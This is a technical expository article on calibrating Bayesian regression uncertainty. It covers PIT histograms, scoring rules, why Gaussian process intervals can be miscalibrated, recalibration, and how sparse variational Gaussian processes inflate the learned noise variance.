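# Calibration of Bayesian regression uncertainty and the recalibration of predictive intervals

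## Predictive distributions, calibration and sharpness

Regression is the task of predicting a numerical outcome y from an input x, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather readings. A Bayesian regression model starts from a prior distribution over the relation between x and y, updates it on data, and outputs a probability distribution over outcomes for each new input instead of a single number. The model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Bayesian models are often miscalibrated, which Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, attribute to wrong modelling assumptions and approximations in the computation. Without changing the trained model, they count how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile and replace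 the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies. Corrections of this kind are called recalibration.

Let F_x denote the cumulative predictive distribution at input x, so that F_x(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. The quantile at level p, written F_x⁻¹(p), is the smallest value at which F_x reaches at least p. A central 90% predictive interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, leaving a predicted probability of 5% on either side. If F_x is a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, that interval runs from 16.7 to 23.3 °C.

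### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions: a collection of random variables, one for each input, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. The standard treatment is that of Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*. The user picks a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function values f(x) and f(x′) vary together. The common squared exponential kernel, a² exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), makes f nearly equal at nearby inputs and lets the connection fade over a distance of roughly ℓ, the length-scale. Each observed outcome is then y = f(x) + ε, where ε is independent normal noise with variance σ², the same at every input. With a prior mean of zero, the distribution of f(x) given the training data is again normal, with

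posterior mean: m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y_train

function variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k(x) contains those between the new input and the training inputs, y_train contains the training outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The function variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus the reduction from what the training data show about f at that point, so it is small near training inputs and returns to the prior value far from them. The training outcomes do not appear in the formula for v(x) and affect it only through a, ℓ and σ, which practitioners usually set by maximising the marginal likelihood, the joint probability density of all the training outcomes under the model.

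These two formulas describe f(x), which we never observe. To predict y, we add the observation noise variance, which gives a normal distribution with mean m(x) and variance v(x) + σ². An interval built from v(x) alone is a credible interval for the function value, while a predictive interval for the next outcome uses v(x) + σ². The two are easy to confuse, partly because software returns either on request. In GPflow, a library for Gaussian processes, `predict_f` returns the mean and variance of the underlying function only. The library GPy has both `predict_noiseless` and `predict`, and the tutorial *The role of noise in GPs* shows that their variances differ by exactly σ². Terminology adds to the confusion, since Kuleshov and colleagues write "credible interval" for intervals meant to contain y.

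The resulting error can be large. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, fits a Gaussian process to 50 points from a known curve with a noise standard deviation of 0.25, and the fit recovers a noise level of 0.24. The 95% credible band contains the whole true curve, and many of the data points lie outside it, as they should. If the function standard deviation at some input is 0.08, the predictive standard deviation is √(0.08² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.25, so the 90% predictive interval is m(x) ± 0.42 while the 90% credible interval is only m(x) ± 0.13. Even if the model is exactly right, a new outcome lands in the credible interval only about 40% of the time, and comparing that with the nominal 90% would make the model look grossly overconfident. More training data increases the discrepancy. Once the function standard deviation has shrunk to 0.02, the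 credible interval contains a new outcome only 11% of the time. In simulations, where the true f is available, the opposite mistake is to check predictive intervals against f, which they nearly always contain, so the model looks far too cautious.

### PIT values and the calibration curve

Checking coverage at 90% examines only one interval. To examine the whole distribution, one computes F_x(y), the predictive cumulative distribution function evaluated at the observed outcome. This number is called the probability integral transform, or PIT, value. For the temperature forecast above, an outcome of 23 °C has a PIT value of 0.93. The transform dates back to at least the 1930s, and its use for judging forecasts comes from Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. Dawid also held that one should judge a forecaster only on the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, regardless of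 the method that produced the forecasts.

PIT values are useful because their distribution under a correct model is always the same. For a continuous F_x, the event F_x(y) ≤ p occurs exactly when y lies at or below the p quantile, and if F_x is the true distribution of y this has probability p. The PIT values are then uniform on [0, 1], whatever the shape of F_x and however it changes with x. Probabilistic calibration is this uniformity taken as a requirement on average over inputs:

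P(F_X(Y) ≤ p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where X and Y are a random input and its outcome. It follows that the interval between any two quantiles p₁ and p₂ contains the outcome with probability p₂ − p₁. The converse does not hold for a single interval. If 10% of outcomes fall below the central 90% interval and none above it, coverage is a perfect 90% and the forecasts are still wrong at both ends.

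A histogram of PIT values, usually with 10 or 20 bins, shows departures from uniformity. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, illustrate this with outcomes from a standard normal distribution and two forecasts that have the correct mean but the wrong standard deviation. The first forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the true value. Outcomes fall in its tails too often, so PIT values pile up near 0 and 1 and the histogram is U-shaped. About 20% of the values lie below 0.05, where 5% should, and the nominal 90% interval covers 59% of outcomes. The second forecast has a standard deviation of 2. Its PIT values cluster around 0.5, so the histogram has a hump in the middle, and the nominal 50% interval covers 82% of outcomes. A histogram that slopes to one side suggests bias, meaning forecasts that are too high or too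 low throughout. These shapes suggest a cause but don't prove it, because forecasts that are too high for half the inputs and too low for the rest can also produce a U shape, even if their widths are correct.

Kuleshov and colleagues plot the same information as a calibration curve. They choose levels p₁, …, p_m and compute for each the observed frequency p̂_j, which is the share of PIT values at or below p_j. Plotting p̂_j against p_j gives a diagonal line for calibrated forecasts. For Pion and Vazquez's two forecasts the exact values are these:

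| Nominal level | Observed frequency, forecast too narrow | Observed frequency, forecast too wide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 74% | 99.5% |

The calibration error condenses the curve into one number, the weighted sum of squared gaps

cal = Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²,

and Kuleshov and colleagues set every weight w_j to 1 in their experiments. On the five levels above, the narrow forecast has an error of 0.070 and the wide one 0.065. The number alone therefore cannot tell overconfidence from excessive caution, and one needs the curve for that. Because it is a sum and not an average, it also grows with the number of levels: on the nine levels 10%, 20%, …, 90% the narrow forecast's error rises to 0.113, so errors from different grids are not comparable. On a finite test set even a correct model leaves a small positive error.

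### Sharpness and scoring rules

A forecast can pass all of these checks and still be nearly useless. For example, a forecast that ignores x and always gives the overall distribution of y, F(y) = P(Y ≤ y), has uniform PIT values by the argument above. Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast because it gives the same historical distribution every day.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used a simulation to measure the effect of ignoring the input. They drew μ from a standard normal distribution 10,000 times, and each time drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ, which serves as the input, and issues the distribution that the outcome is drawn from. The climatological forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

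| | Ideal | Climatological |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| Average CRPS (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The two forecasts have nearly the same coverage, and their PIT histograms are both essentially flat. The climatological intervals are wider, and the difference is modest only because μ accounts for half the variance of the outcome here. If μ accounted for 99% of it, the climatological intervals would be ten times as wide as they need to be.

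The climatological forecast lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the predictive distributions. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can compute it without observing outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues measure it by the average width of central intervals, adding box plots where the widths vary between inputs, while Kuleshov and colleagues use the average predictive variance. Because a sharp forecast can be wrong, Gneiting and colleagues proposed the now-standard rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Kuleshov and colleagues instead take a trained model as given and improve its calibration, accepting that intervals will widen if the model was overconfident.

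The rule is only as good as the notion of calibration it uses, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, class probabilistic calibration as easy to check but weak. A construction by Gneiting and colleagues shows the weakness with two equally frequent kinds of case, whose outcomes are normal with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.0625. One can choose predictive distributions with variances of about 0.63 and 0.16 whose PIT values are exactly uniform over the two kinds together. Their total variance is 0.78 against a true total of 1.06, so they are calibrated on average and sharper overall than the true distributions. Yet both are wrong, because the first is too narrow and the second too wide, and these errors cancel when the PIT values are pooled.

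Scoring rules avoid this trap by giving each forecast a penalty once the outcome is in. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution of the outcome, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Two proper rules dominate in regression. The log score is the negative logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome, −log f_x(y). The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the cumulative distribution with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

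CRPS(F_x, y) = ∫ (F_x(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz = E|Z − y| − ½ E|Z − Z′|,

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from F_x and the integral runs over all real z. The second form is convenient when the model supplies only samples. It also shows that the CRPS has the same unit as y and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

The log score and the CRPS differ most in how they penalize outcomes far from the forecast mean. For the temperature forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, an outcome of 30 °C has a log score of 14.1 and a CRPS of 8.9 °C. At 40 °C, the log score is 51.6 and the CRPS is 18.9 °C. Doubling the error roughly doubles the CRPS and nearly quadruples the log score, so a few outliers can dominate an average log score.

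Neither the CRPS nor the log score is a calibration check. In the simulation with μ, suppose a forecaster sees μ but halves the standard deviation, so that nominal 90% intervals cover 59%. This forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.61, better than the 0.80 of the perfectly calibrated climatological forecast, but its expected log score is worse, at 2.23 against 1.77. The true distribution has the best expected score under both rules, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently, so it makes sense to report a score together with a calibration curve. Readers also need to check whether lower or higher scores are better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work counts lower scores as better, whereas an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery counts higher scores as better.

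### Exchangeable data and the three-way split

Frequencies in past data are a guide to future outcomes only if the past and future data are alike in a specific sense. The usual assumption is that all the data points, past and future, are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if they are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Temperatures on successive days are not exchangeable, because their order carries information.

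Exchangeability allows past data to be used to correct a model's calibration. Suppose a fixed model is used to compute PIT values for 100 exchangeable data points, 99 past and one new. Barring ties, the new point's PIT value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, however poor the model is. The past PIT values therefore show where the new one is likely to fall, and can be used to correct the model's predictions. This argument requires the model to treat all 100 points alike, so it does not hold if the model was trained on the 99 past points.

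Practitioners therefore divide the data into three parts. The training set is used to fit the model, the calibration set to fit the recalibration map, and the test set only to measure the result. Pion and Vazquez describe an extreme case of testing on the training set. A Gaussian process fitted to noise-free data passes through its training points, and its predictive distribution there shrinks to the observed value, so coverage on the training set is 100% at every nominal level, even if coverage elsewhere is very poor. Testing on the calibration set is also misleading, though less obviously, because a flexible recalibration map can fit random variation in that set as well as the model's real errors.

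Kuleshov and colleagues recommend separate datasets for training, recalibration and testing. In their experiments they held out 25% of each standard dataset for testing but fitted the correction on the training data, and reported no significant overfitting. Their models were Bayesian linear regression and neural networks, so this result is weak support for doing the same with a Gaussian process that follows its training points closely. However, splitting a small dataset three ways leaves little data for each purpose, and their smallest had 194 examples. For small datasets they suggest dividing the data into K folds, training K models that each leave one fold out for calibration, and averaging the K outputs at prediction time.

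## Why exact Bayesian regression can be miscalibrated

For a Gaussian process with normal noise, m(x) and v(x) describe the posterior exactly, but this guarantees calibration only for data that come from the model itself. If the predictive intervals contain too few or too many outcomes, the cause is a wrong assumption about the noise distribution, the kernel, or the hyperparameters a, ℓ and σ, which the user treats as known. Variational approximations, covered in the next section, add their own errors.

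### What a Bayesian expects of her own forecasts

*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for Stan, a program for Bayesian computation, gives a short proof of this calibration guarantee. If a parameter is drawn from the prior and data are then drawn from the model with that parameter, the parameter follows the posterior distribution given the data, so a 90% posterior interval contains it with probability 90%. The same argument applies to prediction. If f comes from the prior and the outcomes come from the model, a new outcome has exactly the distribution F_x given the training data, and its PIT value is uniform. This holds for datasets of any size.

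The 90% is an average over the prior, however, and coverage can be very different at particular parameter values. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and we observe one measurement of it with standard normal noise. The posterior mean is half the measurement and the posterior variance is ½. The 90% credible interval contains θ 98% of the time if θ is 0, but only 25% of the time if θ is 3. The 90% predictive intervals for a second measurement have coverage of 93% and 68%, respectively. Values of θ at least as extreme as 3 have a prior probability of only 0.3%, so their low coverage hardly affects the average.

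Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a stronger result for a forecaster who works day by day and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Let Π be her probability distribution over everything she might observe. Pick out a set of days by any rule that uses only what she knows before each outcome. Among the first k days, let π_k be the average probability she gave to the forecast events on the selected days, and p_k the share of those events that occurred. If the selection never ends, then

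p_k − π_k → 0 with Π-probability one.

The proof uses the fact that, under Π, each outcome minus its forecast has mean zero given the past. Properly weighted sums of these differences therefore form a martingale (a process with no predictable drift) that converges. If the event is "the temperature falls in my 75% interval", the theorem implies that she expects 75% coverage in the long run, over all days and over any subset she could have chosen in advance. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the known theorems and found that without feedback she expects calibration only under a further condition. A regression model tested on a batch of new inputs also gets no feedback between predictions, and its predictions all share the same error in f.

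"With Π-probability one" means that the forecaster herself is certain of it, which puts no constraint on the weather. Joseph Kadane pointed out in a comment on Dawid's article that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. Dawid wondered whether some prior could stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Any forecaster is miscalibrated at every probability she announces if rain occurs with probability x + ½ whenever she announces x ≤ ½, and with probability 1 − x whenever she announces x > ½. Days with a 30% forecast then have rain 80% of the time, and days with a 70% forecast have rain 30% of the time.

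Dawid found that forecasts become calibrated in fact, and not just in the forecaster's opinion, if the true distribution belongs to a model with finitely many parameters, the data eventually determine those parameters, and the prior excludes no part of the model. Gaussian process regression can violate these conditions in several ways.

### Misspecified noise

To isolate the effect of assuming normal noise with constant variance, suppose that we know f exactly and fit only that variance by maximum likelihood. In one dataset the noise is normal, with standard deviation 0.5 at half of the inputs and 1.5 at the other half. In another it has a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom everywhere, which produces occasional very large errors. The fitted variance matches the average noise variance in both, and with plenty of data the coverage is as follows:

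| Nominal level | Coverage, noise level varies | Coverage, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.7% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

The two errors produce similar patterns. Intervals at moderate levels are too wide because a few large residuals have inflated the fitted variance, while intervals at extreme levels are too narrow. The PIT histogram has a hump in the middle, and wide bins can hide the excess at the ends. The lowest 0.5% of the PIT scale contains 1.4% of the outcomes in the first dataset and 1.0% in the second, but in a histogram with 10 bins the outermost bins look too empty in both. A user who concludes that the intervals are all too wide and shrinks them by the same factor makes the extreme misses more frequent.

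The difference between the two datasets appears only when coverage is measured separately at different inputs. Coverage is the same at every input when the noise is heavy-tailed. With two noise levels, the 90% interval covers practically every outcome where the noise is low but only 78% where it is high, and the overall coverage of 89% is close to the nominal level.

### Wrong smoothness

The kernel determines how smooth f is assumed to be. Draws from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel have derivatives of every order. With a Matérn kernel, a common alternative, draws have p derivatives when the smoothness parameter ν is p + ½. If the kernel is too smooth for f, the posterior mean smooths over real variation in f and the function variance shrinks too quickly between training points. Intervals for f(x) are then too narrow and the PIT histogram is U-shaped. If the kernel is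 too rough, the intervals are too wide and the histogram is hump-shaped.

In *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, Pion and Vazquez (2024) varied the kernel's smoothness parameter p on noise-free test functions, re-estimating the amplitude and length-scales each time. They measured miscalibration as the absolute gap between coverage and nominal level, averaged over all levels. On a function with four inputs, p = 1 gave an average gap of 0.25 and 90% intervals 0.072 wide on average. Corrections fitted afterwards cut the gap to 0.04 or 0.05 and the width by more than half, so the original intervals were far too wide. On another function, p = 9 gave a gap of 0.24 and a width of 0.0064, and the same corrections halved the gap while roughly doubling the width. Re-estimating the amplitude and length-scales therefore did not make up for the wrong smoothness. It may also make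 the problem harder to notice where data are plentiful. In *Implications of Gaussian process kernel mismatch for out-of-distribution data*, Coker and Doshi-Velez show that a mismatched kernel with learned hyperparameters typically predicts well on inputs like the training inputs but can predict poorly elsewhere.

### Hyperparameters treated as known

Even with the right kernel family and the right noise distribution, the user has to estimate a, ℓ and σ. Write θ for all three together. A full Bayesian treatment gives θ a prior and averages over its posterior, so that the predictive variance has two parts:

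Var(y | data) = E[Var(y | data, θ)] + Var(E[y | data, θ]).

Using only the hyperparameter value that maximises the marginal likelihood drops the second term, which measures how much the predicted mean varies across plausible hyperparameters. The intervals then tend to be too narrow, which makes the PIT histogram U-shaped.

One can calculate the effect of estimating the amplitude a exactly if the data are noise-free draws from the model and the length-scale is known. When a is estimated from n points, the prediction error divided by its estimated standard deviation has a Student t distribution with n degrees of freedom, but the model uses a normal distribution. The resulting undercoverage shrinks quickly with more data, as nominal 90% intervals cover 84% with 5 points, 87% with 10 and 89% with 50.

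The length-scale and noise variance can harm calibration more, because a wiggly function with little noise may fit a small dataset about as well as a smooth function with a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood can then have several peaks. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) reports that the resulting point estimates vary widely and lead to underestimates of predictive uncertainty, and Lalchand, Burt and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, add that the estimates can be severely biased. Simpson (2020), in *Marginalised Gaussian Processes with Nested Sampling*, found substantially better prediction intervals on time series and two-dimensional regression tasks when sampling the hyperparameters instead of optimising them. But sampling averages only over the kernels in the chosen family, so it can't correct for noise or smoothness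 that no member of the family describes.

### Coverage theorems for exact Gaussian processes

Three theoretical papers analyze how fitted Gaussian processes behave as data accumulate and f stays fixed. All three concern intervals or regions for f, not predictive intervals for y.

Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, study noise-free data and estimate only the amplitude a. Every kernel comes with a norm ‖g‖ that is larger for rougher functions, and a function with a finite norm is smoother than typical draws from the prior. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

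â = ‖m‖ / √n,

where m is the posterior mean, which here passes through all the data. If f has a finite norm, ‖m‖ never exceeds ‖f‖, so â shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Let v₁(x) be the function variance for a = 1. The error |f(x) − m(x)| is at most ‖f‖√v₁(x), while the model reports a standard deviation of â√v₁(x). Dividing one by the other gives

|f(x) − m(x)| / (â√v₁(x)) ≤ √n ‖f‖ / ‖m‖.

Since ‖m‖ does not fall to zero as n grows (unless f is zero at all the data points), the true error can exceed the reported standard deviation by at most a factor of order √n. Karvonen and colleagues call this "slow" overconfidence. They give no example of a function for which the model becomes overconfident, and their numerical experiments suggest that the bound is loose. For sufficiently smooth f, they prove that the intervals eventually become too wide. For functions rougher than draws from the prior,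 â grows with n and partly compensates. With a fixed amplitude, the overconfidence could be much worse. The analysis does not cover the case where the length-scale is also estimated.

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, use the data to choose the smoothness. They study an idealised form of regression in which f is a sum of basis functions, such as waves of rising frequency, and each coefficient θ_i is observed with normal noise of variance 1/n. The prior variance of θ_i is i^(−1−2α), and they select α using the marginal likelihood. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability, so it concerns the whole function at once.

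Szabó and colleagues construct functions for which the coverage of this ball tends to zero along a sequence of growing n, even after one inflates the radius by any fixed factor. These functions have long gaps of zero coefficients. At values of n where noise hides everything beyond a gap, the visible part of f looks smoother than the whole, so the selected α is too large and the ball too small. To exclude such cases, they require a "polished tail", meaning that, for a fixed ρ and every large N, the sum of θ_i² over all i ≥ N is at most a fixed multiple of the sum from N to ρN. For these functions the coverage tends to one if one inflates the ball by a large enough constant. Every prior in their family gives probability one to functions with polished tails. A Bayesian who believes her prior therefore gives the bad cases probability zero, much as Dawid's forecaster does her own miscalibration.

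For squared exponential kernels, coverage can fail for ordinary functions. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a close approximation to this kernel, with exponentially shrinking coefficients, in the same idealised setting. They choose the length-scale by marginal likelihood. The coverage of the credible ball then tends to zero for every function whose squared coefficients stay between two fixed multiples of i^(−1−2β), a class that includes typical functions of finite smoothness. This happens even if the ball is inflated by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n), because the selected length-scale is too long and the posterior smooths too much. For analytic functions, which are much smoother, inflating the ball by a constant factor restores coverage.

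Hadji and Szábo also ran 100 simulations of ordinary regression with a noise variance of ½, and counted how often the 95% credible interval at a single input contained f(x):

| Input | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.25 | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| x = 0.3188, the peak of f | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| x = 0.75 | 98% | 92% | 97% |

More data worsened coverage at x = 0.25 and did not improve it at the peak. Multiplying the estimated inverse length-scale parameter by log n, a correction they justify for the idealised model, raised coverage to 97% or 98% at x = 0.25 but only to between 35% and 55% at the peak.

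These failures need not affect predictive intervals for y as much. In this simulation, the credible intervals at n = 100 averaged about 0.4 wide, while a 95% predictive interval would be about 2.8 wide because of the noise. If m(x) were off by 0.4, twice the half-width of the average credible interval, the predictive interval would still cover about 92% of new outcomes. The theorems matter most for predictive intervals when the noise is small compared with the function variance. They apply directly to noise-free problems, where y and f(x) are the same, such as approximating a slow computer simulation.

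The evidence for miscalibration on noisy real data is empirical. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, compared methods on four datasets and found that standard Gaussian process intervals often missed far more outcomes than their nominal level implies.

### The Goldstein-Price experiment

A model can predict accurately and still be poorly calibrated. Pion and Vazquez show this on the Goldstein-Price function, a standard test function with two inputs. They evaluated it without noise at 150 random design points and fitted a Gaussian process with a constant mean and a Matérn kernel. They then drew many random values for the kernel's hyperparameters and computed each model's prediction error and calibration on 1,500 separate test points. They measured calibration by the largest gap between the calibration curve of the PIT values and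 the diagonal.

The maximum-likelihood hyperparameters predicted accurately but were poorly calibrated. Pion and Vazquez (2024) add that, in the same set-up, none of the sampled hyperparameter values gave perfect calibration. This proves little, because chance alone keeps the measured calibration error above zero on 1,500 points. The later paper also identifies a range of combinations of low prediction error and good calibration that no model in the family can reach. Corrections fitted after training did reach this range, without loss of accuracy.

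Therefore, neither a better optimiser nor a different criterion for choosing one set of hyperparameters would have solved the problem. Pion and Vazquez did not try averaging over hyperparameters, so whether that would have helped is unknown. Their experiment also uses a single noise-free function, so it measures calibration for f.

### A better model or a fitted correction

One response to miscalibration is to look for its cause. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising models is a crucial part of Bayesian practice, even though it falls outside the formal theory of Bayesian updating. *Comment* (2008), part of a debate about such checks, assumes the model is wrong and uses checks to learn where it differs from the data. In a posterior predictive check, one draws f and the hyperparameters from the posterior, simulates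 new outcomes at the training inputs, and computes a statistic on both the simulated and the real outcomes. One statistic that can reveal varying noise is the ratio of the residual spread in two regions. If the real ratio is 3 and nearly all simulated ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the model should no longer assume constant noise variance.

The alternative is to keep the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who has already taken her record into account and then changes 30% to 20% because of that record holds two probabilities for the same event, which is incoherent. He thought this harmless for a statistical system, which people use tentatively and modify once it conflicts with reality, and he concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions the same way. He conceded that doing so is not guaranteed to give better results. Kadane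 objected that no finite run of outcomes can establish miscalibration in the long-run sense of the theorem, and asked what should persuade a forecaster to change anything.

Users of regression models prefer a correction mostly for practical reasons, because they need not find the cause of the miscalibration. Papadopoulos stresses that his method requires only exchangeable data, whereas the standard intervals require a correct model. Pion and Vazquez suggest choosing hyperparameters for accuracy and then obtaining reliable intervals by other means.

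The two noise examples show when recalibration is enough. With heavy-tailed noise, the model's distribution has the wrong shape, but the error is the same at every input. A recalibration map fitted to enough PIT values recovers the true distribution exactly, and a Student t noise model could do no better. With two noise levels, the same procedure produces 90% intervals of ±1.92 everywhere. These cover 90% of outcomes on average, but nearly 100% where the noise is low and 80% where it is high. A model with two noise variances gives intervals of ±0.82 and ±2.47, which cover 90% in both regions and are 14% narrower on average. Its user can still fit a recalibration map afterwards to correct any remaining miscalibration.

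## How stochastic variational Gaussian processes distort uncertainty

Exact Gaussian process regression on n data points requires the inverse of the n × n matrix K + σ²I. Computation grows as n³ and memory as n², so a million data points would require a matrix with 10¹² entries. The most popular approximation for large datasets is the stochastic variational Gaussian process (SVGP). It adds its own errors to those of the exact model. The best known is that it attributes too much of the variation in the data to constant noise.

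### Inducing points and the evidence lower bound

An SVGP summarises the training data through M inducing points, a set of input locations z₁, …, z_M that often numbers about a thousand. Let u be the vector of function values at these locations. One gives u a normal distribution q(u) with mean vector m and covariance matrix S, and adjusts m and S during training so that q(u) resembles the posterior. The prior then supplies the rest of the function: given u, the distribution of f(x) is the one that Gaussian process regression would produce from noise-free observations of u. Averaging over q(u) gives a normal distribution for f(x), with

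mean: μ(x) = w(x)ᵀ m

function variance: v(x) = d(x) + w(x)ᵀ S w(x)

The weights are w(x) = K_Z⁻¹ k_Z(x), where K_Z contains the kernel values between pairs of inducing points and k_Z(x) contains those between x and the inducing points. The term d(x) = k(x, x) − k_Z(x)ᵀ K_Z⁻¹ k_Z(x) is the variance f(x) would have if u were known exactly. It is zero at an inducing point and rises to the prior variance far from all of them. The other term comes from uncertainty about u. As in the exact model, the predictive variance for an outcome is v(x) + σ².

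Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. With normal noise it takes the form given by Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner (2020), in *Parametric Gaussian Process Regressors*:

ELBO = Σ_i [ log N(y_i; μ(x_i), σ²) − v(x_i)/(2σ²) ] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

N(y; μ, σ²) is the normal density at y. The expression in square brackets is the average of log N(y_i; f, σ²) when f is drawn from the approximate posterior at x_i, because the expected value of (y_i − f)² is (y_i − μ(x_i))² + v(x_i). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q(u) differs from the prior p(u), and is zero if the two are equal. The ELBO is lower than the log marginal likelihood by the KL divergence of the approximate posterior from the exact one.

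The first part of the ELBO is a sum over data points, so the rescaled sum over a random batch of perhaps 1,000 points is an unbiased estimate of it. Each training step uses one batch to update m, S, the inducing locations, the kernel hyperparameters and σ² together. The computation per step depends on M and the batch size but not on n.

### The learned noise variance

The derivative of the ELBO with respect to σ², with everything else fixed, is

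Σ_i [ −1/(2σ²) + ((y_i − μ(x_i))² + v(x_i))/(2σ⁴) ]

because the KL term does not contain σ². Setting this to zero gives

σ² = average of (y_i − μ(x_i))² + average of v(x_i),

where both averages run over the training set. If the mean squared training residual is 0.04 and the mean function variance is 0.01, the learned noise variance is 0.05. The average predictive variance at the training inputs is then 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, half as much again as the mean squared residual.

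The intervals are not necessarily too wide, even though the function variance appears to count twice. Exact Gaussian process regression satisfies the same equation when σ² maximises the marginal likelihood. The fitted mean partly follows the noise in the training outcomes, so it lies closer to them than to new outcomes. If the model is correct, the expected squared residual at a training point is σ² − v(x_i), while the expected squared error for a new outcome at the same input is σ² + v(x_i). With σ² = 0.05 and v = 0.01, these are 0.04 and 0.06, as in the example.

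With too few inducing points, the mean cannot follow all of f, so the residuals in the equation grow. The function variance in the equation also includes d(x), which more training data cannot reduce while the inducing points and the kernel stay the same. Both effects make the learned noise larger than in the exact model.

The extreme case has no inducing points. The mean is then zero everywhere, and v(x) equals the prior variance a². The ELBO is highest at a = 0, with σ² equal to the mean squared outcome. If the data consist of a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 0.05, the learned noise variance is 1.05 and the function variance is zero. The total variance is right on average, but the model gives the same climatological forecast for every input. A real SVGP lies between this case and the exact model.

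### Opposite biases in two sparse approximations

Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, compared the variational method with an older one called FITC (fully independent training conditional), which uses inducing points but changes the model instead of bounding its likelihood. If q(u) is set to its best value, both methods have objectives that depend only on the hyperparameters and the inducing locations:

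variational: log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − Σ_i d(x_i)/(2σ²)

FITC: log N(y; 0, Q + D + σ²I)

Here y is the vector of training outcomes, Q is the inducing-point approximation to K, and D is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries d(x_i).

In the variational objective, Q has rank M, so σ² is the only variance the model has in the other n − M directions in the space of outcomes. If f varies in those directions, only raising σ² can reduce the penalty for the misfit. The term with d(x_i) also shrinks as σ² grows. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the variational method tends to overestimate the noise.

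FITC has the opposite bias because D acts as extra noise that varies with the input. This noise is zero at an inducing point and large far from all of them. An optimiser can place inducing points near inputs whose outcomes happen to lie close to the mean and let D account for the deviations elsewhere, so σ² can fall. Bauer and colleagues demonstrate this on 100 points from a standard one-dimensional dataset, for which the exact model estimates a noise standard deviation of 0.274. The best FITC solution they found had 8 inducing points and almost no estimated noise, although its mean did not pass through all the data. The variational method, also with 8 inducing points, reproduced the exact predictive distribution almost perfectly.

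More inducing points help the variational method but not necessarily FITC. Bauer and colleagues prove that adding an inducing point anywhere either improves the variational bound or leaves it unchanged. They also started both methods with one inducing point on each of the 100 training inputs, where both match the exact model. The variational solution stayed there, with a negative log marginal likelihood of 33.9. FITC lowered its objective to 28.4 by moving several inducing points on top of each other. An SVGP user who suspects inflated noise can therefore raise M and see whether the learned σ² falls.

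Jankowiak and colleagues trace the problem to an asymmetry in the ELBO. The predictive variance is the sum of the noise variance σ² and the function variance v(x), but the ELBO divides each squared residual by σ² alone. A larger v(x_i) therefore does not reduce the penalty for a large residual at x_i, and it adds a penalty of v(x_i)/(2σ²). Only a larger σ² reduces the penalty for large residuals, and σ² is the same at every input.

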